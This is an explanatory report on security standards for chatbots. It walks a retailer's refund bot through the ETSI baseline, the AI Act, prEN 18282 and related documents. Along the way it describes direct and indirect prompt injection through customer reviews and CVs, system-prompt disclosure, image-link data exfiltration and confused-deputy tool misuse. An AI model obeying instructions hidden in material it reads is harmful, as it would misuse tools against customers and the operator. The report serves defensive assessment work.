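# Security standards for chatbots and conversational AI interfaces

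## What a chatbot consists of, how it is attacked and what a standard can require

A chatbot, or bot, is a deployed system that answers or acts on typed or spoken requests in natural language. Early bots matched each message against hand-written rules. They needed thousands of rules to work properly, according to *Threat-Based Analysis and Management of Security Risks in AI Chatbot Systems* (Oras, 2025). Many current bots generate their replies with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. They can also look up records and carry out transactions, which gives an attacker more to gain.

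Security standards for AI systems, which are recent, set requirements that an organisation can check a chatbot against. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued a first set of minimum requirements for AI systems in April 2025 and turned it into a European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), that December. Like most documents in the field, the standard covers AI systems in general, so an assessor has to work out what each requirement means for a chatbot.

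Responsibility usually falls on two roles, and one organisation can hold both. The operator, which ETSI calls the "System Operator", is the organisation that deploys the chatbot and is responsible for it while it is in use. The developer creates or adapts the model or the system.

### A retailer's bot

An online retailer might have a bot that handles 40,000 conversations a month. The retailer has not trained its own model. Its server uses an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to call another, to send each request to a model that another company runs. Before the model answers, the bot fetches relevant passages from the retailer's help pages and from customer reviews. The bot also has three tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something in another system. One looks up an order, one changes a delivery address, and one issues refunds of up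 to 50 euros.

Businesses often build chatbots on another company's model. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes a scenario in which a small retailer does this to recommend products and track orders. The retailer is the operator. Both the retailer and the model provider are developers, because ETSI's definition covers anyone who creates or adapts an AI system.

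### One message, from the chat window to the log

Oras divides a simple chatbot into a user interface, a back end that processes and transmits data, a component that generates responses and an optional knowledge base. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund, the message passes through all of these parts, and each gives an attacker a different opportunity.

The interface is a chat window on the retailer's website. Anyone who can type there can attempt prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the user types the text, for example by posing as a store manager and ordering the bot to skip the refund rules. Some definitions of prompt injection are broader. In the guide, ETSI uses the term for any prompt that produces unintended or harmful outputs, which would include one that merely coaxes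 the model into rude language. Anyone reading a test report should check which definition applies.

An attacker can also send more or longer messages than the retailer planned for. This can exhaust the bot's capacity and make it unavailable to customers. It can also exhaust the retailer's budget, because model companies commonly charge by the amount of text they process. The budget problem is harder to notice, since the bot may keep working while the retailer pays for the traffic.

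Before the bot discusses an order, the customer logs in and the website opens a session, a record that ties later requests to that account. Someone with stolen credentials, such as a customer's password or session token, can get whatever the bot would give the customer. The retailer also has to protect its own credential, the secret key that identifies its server to the model company, because anyone who copies it can run other traffic at the retailer's expense. In later steps, the session is the bot's best evidence of who is asking, since anyone can type a name or an order number into the chat.

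The back end now assembles the model's input. It begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which the user normally does not see. Here they might set the bot's tone and explain when a refund is due. In system prompt disclosure, a user gets the model to reveal these instructions. The damage depends on what the retailer wrote. Revealing instructions about tone does little harm, but an attacker could exploit a password or the threshold below which nobody reviews a refund.

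In the next step, retrieval, the back end fetches documents or records and adds them to the input. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the bot will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate puts hidden text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The retailer faces the same risk from customer reviews. Staff write the help pages, but almost anyone can post a review, and they can do so without opening the chat window. The attack can reach any customer whose question causes the back end to fetch that review. This differs from data poisoning, which ETSI defines as the introduction of malicious data into training datasets, because a hostile review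 does not change the model. Once the retailer deletes the review from the knowledge base, later searches cannot return it.

The assembled text then goes to the model company. A compromised supplier is one whose product or service an attacker has tampered with to reach its customers. It could be the model company, a hosting firm or the publisher of a software library. The retailer cannot inspect the model behind the API, so it depends on due diligence and on what the contract requires the supplier to disclose.

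The model's reply may also disclose personal data that the user has no right to see. It can come from the model's training data, from retrieved documents or from a tool that returned another customer's order. The retailer has little influence over the training data, but it controls what its own back end puts into the model's input.

To issue the refund, the model produces text that names a tool and the values to use, and the back end runs the tool with those values. The danger is excessive permissions, which let a tool do more than the job requires. For example, an order lookup might accept any order number, whoever is logged in. ETSI uses the related term "excessive agency" for a system that can decide or act beyond its intended scope. To estimate the harm, David C recommends asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

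The retailer's 50-euro limit caps only a single refund. If an attacker obtained one maximum refund in every thousandth conversation, the retailer would lose 40 × 50 = 2,000 euros a month. With one in every conversation, it would lose 2 million, and more if the tool accepts repeated calls within a conversation. The retailer needs a second limit, per customer and per day, that the back end enforces.

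The answer then appears in the customer's browser. Unsafe display of output means the interface treats the model's text as code or active content. A script in the answer could then run with the customer's access to the site. Even without a script, an image link can leak data from the conversation, because the browser requests the image automatically and the link's address can contain that data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that this technique worked against ChatGPT's macOS app.

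Last, the back end logs the message, the model's input and output, and any tool calls. Logging doesn't block attacks, but David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. The log also collects names, addresses and complaints, so the retailer has to protect it like any other store of personal data.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

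SQL injection is a similar, older problem. Websites query databases in a language called SQL, and an attacker can type a fragment of SQL into a form field. If the site pastes that text into its own query, the database runs it as a command. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database cannot run the text as a command.

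David C argues that the comparison with prompt injection is dangerous because a language model has no equivalent of this remedy. The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved reviews as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token from the whole sequence, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as content.

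Developers do label the parts with special markers, which show the model where the user's turn begins or where a tool's output ends. Training encourages the model to give some parts more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether the model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to identify the label. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

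They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, which included passages of the model's own reasoning. With the correct labels, the probe gave those passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all labels removed and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's text. In that last case, the probability of "user" was just 2%, so the style of the writing had more effect than its label. These figures come from one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested user-style text across several models. If they are right about the mechanism, a model can give a customer's authority to a review that sounds like a customer's request, even though the back end labelled the review correctly.

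Nobody yet knows whether this can be fixed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. David C is slightly more cautious and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Neither offers proof. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several lines of research that might produce a hard security boundary, such as blocks of data that the model can read but that cannot change its goals or permissions. For now, it regards delimiters, labels and written warnings as useful practices that do not create such a boundary.

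### Which ordinary checks still work

This undermines some of the most efficient checks assessors have. With ordinary software, an assessor can read every database query, confirm that each is parameterised, and conclude that SQL injection will fail whatever an attacker types. An assessor cannot reach such a broad conclusion about prompt injection by inspecting a chatbot.

Input validation is also less effective for chatbots. A program can reject a postcode that has the wrong form, but a complaint about a kettle has no correct form. Filters that block known attack phrases do not solve this problem, since attackers can keep rephrasing. Test results are also less informative. If a bot resists a thousand hostile messages, the tester has learned how that version handles those messages, but much less about how it handles other wordings. Many bots also choose their words partly at random, so a message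 that fails once may succeed on a later attempt.

Checks on the software around the model remain effective. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Every action the model requests should pass through a reference monitor, a component outside the model that permits or refuses the action according to a set policy. In the retailer's case, the back end would refuse to look up any order that does not belong to the logged-in account, whatever the model requested. An assessor can read that code and test it in the usual way.

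But a correct ownership check does not stop every attack. Suppose a hostile review causes the bot to change the delivery address on the chatting customer's order. The request comes from the right session, concerns the right order and uses a permitted tool, so the check passes and the parcel goes to the attacker. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a component uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage, and to reconsider using an LLM if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

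David C favours a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the content it is processing. If the rule were applied strictly, the retailer's bot would lose its refund and address tools as soon as a review entered its input, and would not regain them while the review remained in the conversation history. The retailer could instead build two bots, one that reads reviews and answers product questions and one that has the tools and never sees a review. Or it could ask the customer to confirm each address change on a separate page. Confirmation is the weaker alternative, because people approve prompts they have not understood.

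The retailer does have one advantage over the operator of a general-purpose agent. Its bot has only three fixed tools, so the retailer can write a short policy in advance. A general-purpose agent needs different permissions for each task, and turning a user's loosely worded request into a precise policy is still a research problem.

### Security, content safety and accuracy

Security concerns whether an attacker can see information they shouldn't (confidentiality), make it incorrect or incomplete (integrity), or stop the system from working when people need it (availability). Content safety concerns harmful or offensive output, and accuracy concerns whether the bot's statements are true. If a retailer's bot tells a customer about a 60-day return period that doesn't exist, that is an accuracy failure if the bot made it up unprompted, but a security problem if the bot said it because someone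 planted the claim in a review.

ETSI's guide excludes the misuse of AI systems, such as producing misinformation, from its scope, but notes that many of the same controls help against it. The overlap is greatest in the tools a chatbot can use. A back end that blocks refunds to the wrong customer does so whether an attack or the model's own error caused the request. Plain-text answers have no comparable safeguard, so a chatbot can meet every security requirement and still misstate the returns policy.

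### The kinds of document

People use the word "standard" for documents with different purposes. A risk list, such as the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP (2026), an open community for software security, names and ranks what can go wrong. It helps a team decide where to look, but a chatbot cannot conform to it. Guidance offers explanations and examples. ETSI's guide is guidance because it is a Technical Report, and ETSI does not allow requirements in documents of that type. The guide also doesn't explain how to verify that a system meets each provision.

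A baseline sets minimum security requirements for a whole class of systems. The ETSI baseline groups its numbered provisions under thirteen principles, which run from design to the disposal of data and models. Much of it is general because it has to cover systems as different as fraud detectors and chatbots. A verification standard is more specific and breaks security down into statements about an application that an assessor can check one at a time.

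The management-system standards ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for AI, apply to organisations. They cover matters such as how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk and reviews its own work. The retailer could hold a certificate for either without anyone having tried to attack its bot. The certificate may not cover the bot, so a buyer should check its scope.

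A harmonised standard is defined by its legal role, so it can also be a baseline. European standards bodies write it at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, it gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the parts of the law the standard covers. Not every European Standard has this status. Under ETSI's drafting rules (2026), the foreword of a harmonised standard must identify it as one, and the foreword of the AI baseline contains no such statement. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) was still a draft in July 2026, as the "pr" in its number, prEN 18282, indicates, so it gave no presumption of conformity.

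### "Shall" and "should"

The verb in a standard's provision determines how binding the provision is. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement that allows no deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, which prefers one course but leaves others open. "May" gives permission, and "can" states only that something is possible. Conformity means meeting every applicable requirement of a named version of the standard, so "shall" binds those who claim conformity or are obliged to conform by contract or law.

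In the baseline, ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, but only recommends that they analyse the logs to detect anomalies and breaches. A retailer that records all 40,000 conversations but never checks them for signs of attack would still meet the requirement. An assessment that covers only the mandatory "shall" provisions would not reveal that the logs go unchecked.

A provision that uses "shall" can still be imprecise. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but gives no measure of how well. If the provision is read literally, no chatbot that uses current models could be shown to meet it, and ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the baseline that AI systems retain a higher level of risk after controls are in place. Provision 5.1.2-6 is easier to apply. It requires that a system's permissions on other systems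 go no further than its function needs, and that someone assess their risks. For the retailer's bot, an assessor can go through the three tools and check whether order lookup reaches other customers' orders, who can trigger an address change, and what limits total refunds. Both provisions still need an assessment criterion, which states the check and evidence an assessor uses to judge whether a requirement is met. For Provision 5.1.2-2, someone has to decide which attacks to try and how many successful ones to tolerate.

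## Choosing the standards that apply, and how they relate to wider baselines

Before choosing attacks and tolerances, an assessor has to find out which documents the bot must meet. No single standard covers every part of a chatbot, so the assessor usually needs the laws that bind the bot, any standards named in a contract, and one or two voluntary documents specific enough to test against. Which documents apply depends mostly on who runs the bot, what it does and where its users live, and the choice of model has little effect.

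### Seven questions, in order

Roles come first because nearly every document assigns its requirements to a role. The legal questions come before the contractual one because a contract can add to a legal duty but cannot remove it.

1. Who is the developer and who is the operator? The names of the roles change from one document to the next. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts most duties on the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed, and places it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, takes over these definitions. It also takes over the Act's use of "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others. A contract that binds "the operator" therefore reaches more companies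 under the Act's definition than under ETSI's.

2. Is the bot a product placed on the EU market, or a hosted service? Products with digital elements fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the first European standard to support that law came out on 18 November 2026. Its scope includes cloud functions that support a product, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A bot that exists only on a website is normally a service.

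3. Does the bot control devices? If it can unlock a door or switch off a heater, a successful prompt injection has physical effects. Standards for connected devices then join the set.

4. Does the bot serve a high-risk use under the AI Act? The purpose decides this, whatever the technology. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include scoring exams, sorting CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. A bot that interviews job applicants and ranks them would probably count. The same model answering questions about parcels would not.

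5. Which countries' users does the bot serve? The AI Act reaches companies outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market. China has its own requirements for generative AI services. In the United States, the main federal documents on AI security are voluntary for private companies.

6. Does the bot run on a messaging network? If customers reach it through a messaging app, the operator also has to follow the network's rules for business accounts, and part of the conversation's security is in the network's hands.

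7. What do customers and business partners demand by contract? A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. It should name the version, because a supplier can otherwise choose whichever edition is easier to meet.

Banks and card companies contractually require shops to follow security standards written by the PCI Security Standards Council. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the council's guidance for AI in payment environments asks for a person's approval when an AI agent's action involves cardholder data. Giving a help bot a refund tool can make it part of a payment system, which a retailer might not expect.

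### The retailer, a hospital and a smart speaker

The online retailer is both the operator of its bot and one of its developers. It is probably both provider and deployer under the AI Act, because it put the bot into service under its own name. The bot is a hosted service, it controls no devices, and helping people buy kettles is not a high-risk use. General data protection law applies to the names and addresses in the conversations, and the AI Act requires that customers can tell they are talking to a machine. Neither law contains a list of AI security requirements for an assessor to check.

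The retailer therefore has to choose its own standards. The ETSI baseline suits it as a list of overall duties, and it could add OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) for testing. It would need to reconsider which standards apply if it put the bot into a shopping app, which could count as a product, or if the refund tool handled card numbers, which would make the card industry's guidance relevant. With one refund in every fifty of its 40,000 monthly conversations, a person would have 800 refunds a month to approve. Designing the tool to pass only an order number and an amount to the payment company would be cheaper, though the retailer should ask that company whether such a refund still involves cardholder data.

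A hospital might buy a bot from a software company so that patients can book, move and cancel appointments on its website and through a messaging app. The software company is the developer and the hospital is the operator. A bot that only offers available appointment slots is unlikely to be high-risk. That changes if the hospital wants it to judge how urgently patients need care, because Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Software that helps to diagnose or treat people can also be a medical device, in which case a separate set of rules also applies.

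A few extra questions to patients could thus move both companies into another legal category, so the contract should state who may add them. The contract is also the hospital's main way to get evidence. The hospital can name a version of the ETSI baseline, ask for the results of attack tests and require a certificate whose scope includes the bot. Using the messaging app also means following the network's own rules, and the hospital should decide which appointment details may be sent through the app at all.

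The smart speaker faces the most requirements, even though it could run on the same model as the retailer's bot. Suppose a manufacturer sells one in the EU that plays music, answers questions and unlocks the front door. The manufacturer builds the assistant and runs its cloud service, so it is both developer and operator. The household is not a deployer, since the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use, but a hotel that put the speaker in its rooms would be. Ordinary home use is not normally high-risk under the Act. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the speaker as a product, along with the cloud functions it depends on. Because the speaker controls a door lock, standards for connected devices also apply. General product standards barely address prompt injection, so the manufacturer still needs an AI baseline for the assistant.

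### What the wider baselines add

ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard business customers are most likely to ask about. Besides its management clauses, it has an annex of 93 controls on subjects such as access, suppliers and logging. The organisation selects the controls it needs to address its risks and justifies every omission in a "statement of applicability". An assessor can ask for that statement, and then for proof that the controls cover the secret key for the model provider's API, the contract with that provider, and the stored conversation logs.

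ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure and applies it to the management of AI. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned web summary, its annex has 38 controls on subjects such as data governance and third parties, and the standard leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001. For a bot, its main addition is a record of decisions. The organisation has to assess how an AI system could affect people, so an assessor can expect to find out who approved the refund tool and which harms they considered. The standard doesn't cover how to stop a hostile review from triggering that tool.

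ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026), advises organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems on security threats specific to those systems. Anyone who read about it earlier may still think it is a draft. IsecT (2026), in *ISO/IEC 27090*, describes at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with about a page on each covering the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect, which could help a team list its threats.

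It remains guidance, so a bot cannot conform to it. IsecT, a consultancy, also criticises its focus on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders, which leaves out most accidents and dishonest staff. The retailer would have to consider separately what happens if an employee plants a false returns policy in the help pages. IsecT adds that the standard deals much more with threats to the system's owner than with harm to users or third parties, which matters for any public bot.

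The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on two documents that are further from completion. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. Its preliminary draft has three focus areas: securing AI system components, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first is about the bot itself, although the third matters to operators whose attackers use AI to write and vary their prompts. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, which now replaces "AI" in much of NIST's material, so a search may need both names.

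The control overlays are more concrete. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is too general to apply to a bot unchanged, so an overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system and adapts them. NIST was still developing its overlays for securing AI systems when it gave an update at a workshop in January 2026. US federal agencies already use the catalogue, so companies that sell bots to them have the strongest reason to follow this work. For the retailer, neither NIST document is a sensible basis for a contract until it is final.

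The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, may be the most useful wider baseline for a company like the retailer. It groups its controls into 18 domains and explains how different companies in the supply chain should implement them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) are for companies that build applications for end users on top of models. That describes the retailer well, while the company behind the API would be a model provider. The distinction helps with a common problem in assessments, where the retailer and its supplier each say the other is responsible for every control.

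Each entry begins with a short control specification, followed by guidelines for all providers and then guidelines for the particular role. Control A&A-02, for instance, calls for independent audit and assurance assessments at least once a year. Under its guidelines, assessors should be independent of the teams that build and run the system, use adversarial testing where applicable, and repeat the assessment after significant changes. For an application provider, the guidelines on risk-based planning focus on integration security, input and output checks, and user protection. They also give priority to bots with public interfaces, among other systems.

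Much of the text is still about management. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to collect inference logs, security configurations and the results of output validation tests, which is a good starting list of evidence for a bot. Its guidelines on planning, evidence and remediation don't specify how many attacks to attempt or what attack success rate to tolerate. The retailer would learn that it needs a yearly test and an independent tester, but it would still have to design the test.

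### The AI Act's cybersecurity article

Article 15(5) of the AI Act comes closest in EU law to a security requirement written for AI. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

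The article does not name prompt injection, but direct and indirect injection both fit its general duty because they are attempts to alter what a system does. The article requires "appropriate" defences, which leaves the provider of a high-risk bot to argue that its own are good enough.

No bot has to meet Article 15(5) yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 15 is in section 2. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2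 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. The hospital's bot could fall under either date, depending on whether it became high-risk as a triage system or as part of a medical device.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that in May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, arrived in October 2026. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 covers quality management, so a company that meets it gains no presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity article.

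### The draft standard prEN 18282

The standard meant to support Article 15(5) is prEN 18282. It went out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and the public comment, in May 2026. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until 15 July. A Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, still shows it as under development. The draft's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, though that could slip. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some delayed AI drafts can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, with comments carried over to the next version. Skipping the vote could help prEN 18282 meet its publication date, but it is unclear whether it is one of those drafts.

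The draft's structure follows the article. For each of the five problems, CEN and CENELEC list measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, where "control" means limiting the consequences. The draft explicitly protects a bot's system prompt, because its definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting system prompts or embedded instructions. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. But generative AI threats share one subclause of about a page, while the measures for the five problems fill about eleven pages. That balance seems to suit a medical image classifier better than a bot with a refund tool.

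An assessor will probably turn first to the clause on verification and testing. It covers adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and red-team testing, in which people play the attacker. It also includes assumptions about how much the attacker knows, which can decide a result because a tester who has read the retailer's system prompt can write much better attacks than someone who has only the chat window. The subclause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so providers will probably still have to set thresholds for their own systems.

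Two limits on the draft matter more for chatbots than for most AI systems. First, it excludes conventional cybersecurity of the supporting infrastructure. For the retailer, the most dependable defence against a false refund is an ordinary ownership check in the back end. An assessor who regards that check as conventional security could pass the bot under prEN 18282 without examining the check. Second, where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Two bots could therefore conform with very different defences, and the conformity result alone would not show which defences each one has.

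CEN and CENELEC allow for use of the standard outside high-risk AI, so the retailer could adopt it voluntarily once it is final. For now, the draft's cover carries a warning that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard, so a supplier that advertised conformity with "EN 18282" in December 2026 would be citing a standard that does not yet exist.

### The documents compared

"Unit" in the table means the smallest piece that an assessor can judge separately. The last column shows whether each document provides a way to judge it.

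| Document | Scope | Status in late 2026 | Legal force | Unit of requirement | States checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI baseline, EN 304 223 | All AI systems | Published December 2025 | Voluntary unless a contract or law names it | Provision ("shall" or "should") | Not in the standard itself |
| OWASP AISVS | AI applications | Publicly available | Voluntary | Verification requirement | Yes, each requirement is worded as a check |
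| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's information security | Published | Voluntary, common in contracts | Management clause or control | Only in general terms |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Published | Voluntary | Management clause or control | Only in general terms |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats specific to AI systems | Published October 2026 | None, guidance | Advice for each threat | No, but it explains detection |
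| NIST Cyber AI Profile | AI security, AI-enabled defence and attack | Preliminary draft under revision | None, voluntary framework | Security outcome | No |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Selected kinds of AI system | In development | None yet, likely to matter to suppliers of US agencies | Control from SP 800-53 | Not in the overlay concept itself |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | AI providers, by role in the supply chain | Application-provider guidelines released June 2026 | Voluntary | Control specification | Partly, through guidelines on evidence |
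| AI Act, Article 15(5) | High-risk AI systems | In force, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding law | Legal duty | No |
| CEN and CENELEC prEN 18282 | High-risk AI systems, others by choice | Draft after enquiry | None until published, presumption of conformity only after citation | Requirement or measure | Yes, it has testing and acceptance clauses |

The documents with the most legal force are the least useful for testing. The retailer partly makes up for this by pairing the ETSI baseline, which sets out the duties, with AISVS, which provides the checks.

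### How mappings work

A company that has collected evidence for one standard will want to reuse it for another. Mappings, or crosswalks, make this easier by linking requirements on the same subject in different documents. To make one, an analyst breaks both documents into their smallest units and, for each unit of the first, looks for units of the second on the same subject. The analyst then judges whether the units require the same thing, one contains the other, or they overlap. A table that only lists requirement numbers side by side omits that judgement, and readers tend to assume that the paired requirements are equivalent.

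Requirements that share a row in a mapping between standards can still differ substantially, as logging shows. ETSI requires logging but only recommends analysis, while the logging control in ISO/IEC 27001 covers producing, storing, protecting and analysing logs. Any reasonable mapping would link the two, although on the text alone the ISO control is stronger because it includes analysis. However, an organisation can omit that control if it justifies the omission, and its ISO certificate might cover only departments unrelated to the AI system. The ETSI requirement applies to the AI system under assessment, and the organisation cannot choose to omit it.

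If the retailer can prove that its staff analyse the bot's logs under ISO/IEC 27001, it can use the same proof for ETSI's requirement and for the recommendation. Evidence that covers only ETSI's requirement is not enough for ISO/IEC 27001. Before relying on a mapped pair, an assessor should compare the verb, the party that has to act, the system in scope and the evidence needed, because a difference in any of them can make the retailer's existing evidence unusable.

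ETSI's mappings of its baseline to documents from NIST and Singapore need the same care. NIST's framework describes outcomes that an organisation chooses to pursue, and Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems are voluntary, so a row in a mapping can link an ETSI "shall" to text that is not mandatory. The row helps someone who has to explain the retailer's controls to a customer in Singapore, but it does not prove that a bot built to the Singaporean guidelines meets the European provision. The abbreviation "CSA" can mean the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore or the Cloud Security Alliance, and both publish documents on AI security.

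Standards can also define the same term differently. ETSI limits data poisoning to training datasets, but prEN 18282, a draft from CEN and CENELEC, also includes data used during retrieval or inference (when the model is answering). The hostile review in the retailer's knowledge base is therefore data poisoning under the draft but not under the ETSI baseline. An analyst who matched the two documents by keyword would link a control that protects training data to one that must also protect customer reviews. Because the retailer doesn't train a model, it could mark the ETSI requirement as not applicable, follow the mapping, and wrongly drop the prEN 18282 control, which its bot needs most.

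NIST is trying to reduce this kind of confusion with a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and their mitigations, which focuses on agents (NIST, 2026). It released the draft on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its indexes let other documents refer precisely to a particular attack. If standards bodies adopt those references, an analyst could match requirements by the attack they address. This would reduce false matches caused by differences in wording, but the analyst would still have to compare how much each requirement demands.

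## The European baseline for AI systems applied to a chatbot

EN 304 223, the ETSI baseline that would set the retailer's overall duties, began as a British government document. The UK consulted on a set of AI security requirements between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents supported the plan. The government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January. The code was voluntary, but it used "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do because the government intended to submit it to ETSI. ETSI published its own version that April as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December.

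The text changed little between the UK code, the April specification and the European Standard. Provision 5.2.5-2.1 of the standard, on independent testers, has the same wording as paragraph 9.2.1 of the UK code. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* counted 72 items in the April specification, and the European Standard also has 72. The text's status did change, because national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. A contract may therefore cite the same text with a national prefix.

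The companion guide, TR 104 128, also started in the UK. The government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, to show how organisations could meet the code. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes four organisations that build a chatbot on another company's model: a large enterprise that automates routine customer service, a small shop, a hospital that gives general health advice and books appointments, and a local council that handles planning applications. He left out methods for checking conformity because standards bodies write those in a separate process.

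ETSI's guide of May 2025 keeps the four cases under the heading "Chatbot App" and offers suggestions for them under almost every provision. The four cases mostly share one set of suggestions, although a council chatbot that accepts documents from the public faces different attacks than a shop chatbot that answers product questions. ETSI allows other solutions, so a chatbot can conform without following any of the suggestions. The guide also predates the European Standard, and its wording of some provisions differs slightly. An assessor should therefore take the requirements from the standard and use the guide only for examples.

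### Five phases and 72 provisions

The standard groups its 13 principles into five phases of a system's life. Each provision's number shows its clause and its position there. For example, 5.2.5-2.1 expands on the second provision of clause 5.2.5, which contains Principle 9, on testing. The table counts every numbered provision, including those that expand on others.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Contain "shall" | Only "should" |
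|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 to 4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 to 9 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11 and 12 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Four of the 49 provisions with "shall" also contain a "should". Under 5.1.2-7, for instance, a retailer that uses an outside provider must carry out due diligence, but ETSI only recommends making sure the provider follows the standard. An assessor who records a single result for each provision would lose that distinction.

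All six provisions on the supply chain contain the mandatory "shall", but only two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring do. This suits chatbots poorly, because their resistance to attack is hard to judge from design documents and shows mainly in testing and use. A retailer with good records and purchasing procedures could meet every requirement with very little adversarial testing.

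### Who has to act

ETSI divides most of the duties among developers, System Operators and data custodians. Of the 49 provisions with "shall", 32 require System Operators to act, alone or with others, and ten apply only to developers. The retailer is also a developer, so it has to consider those ten as well, although some will not apply in practice. For example, one requires developers to release cryptographic hashes (a kind of digital fingerprint) for model components they make available to others, and the retailer distributes none.

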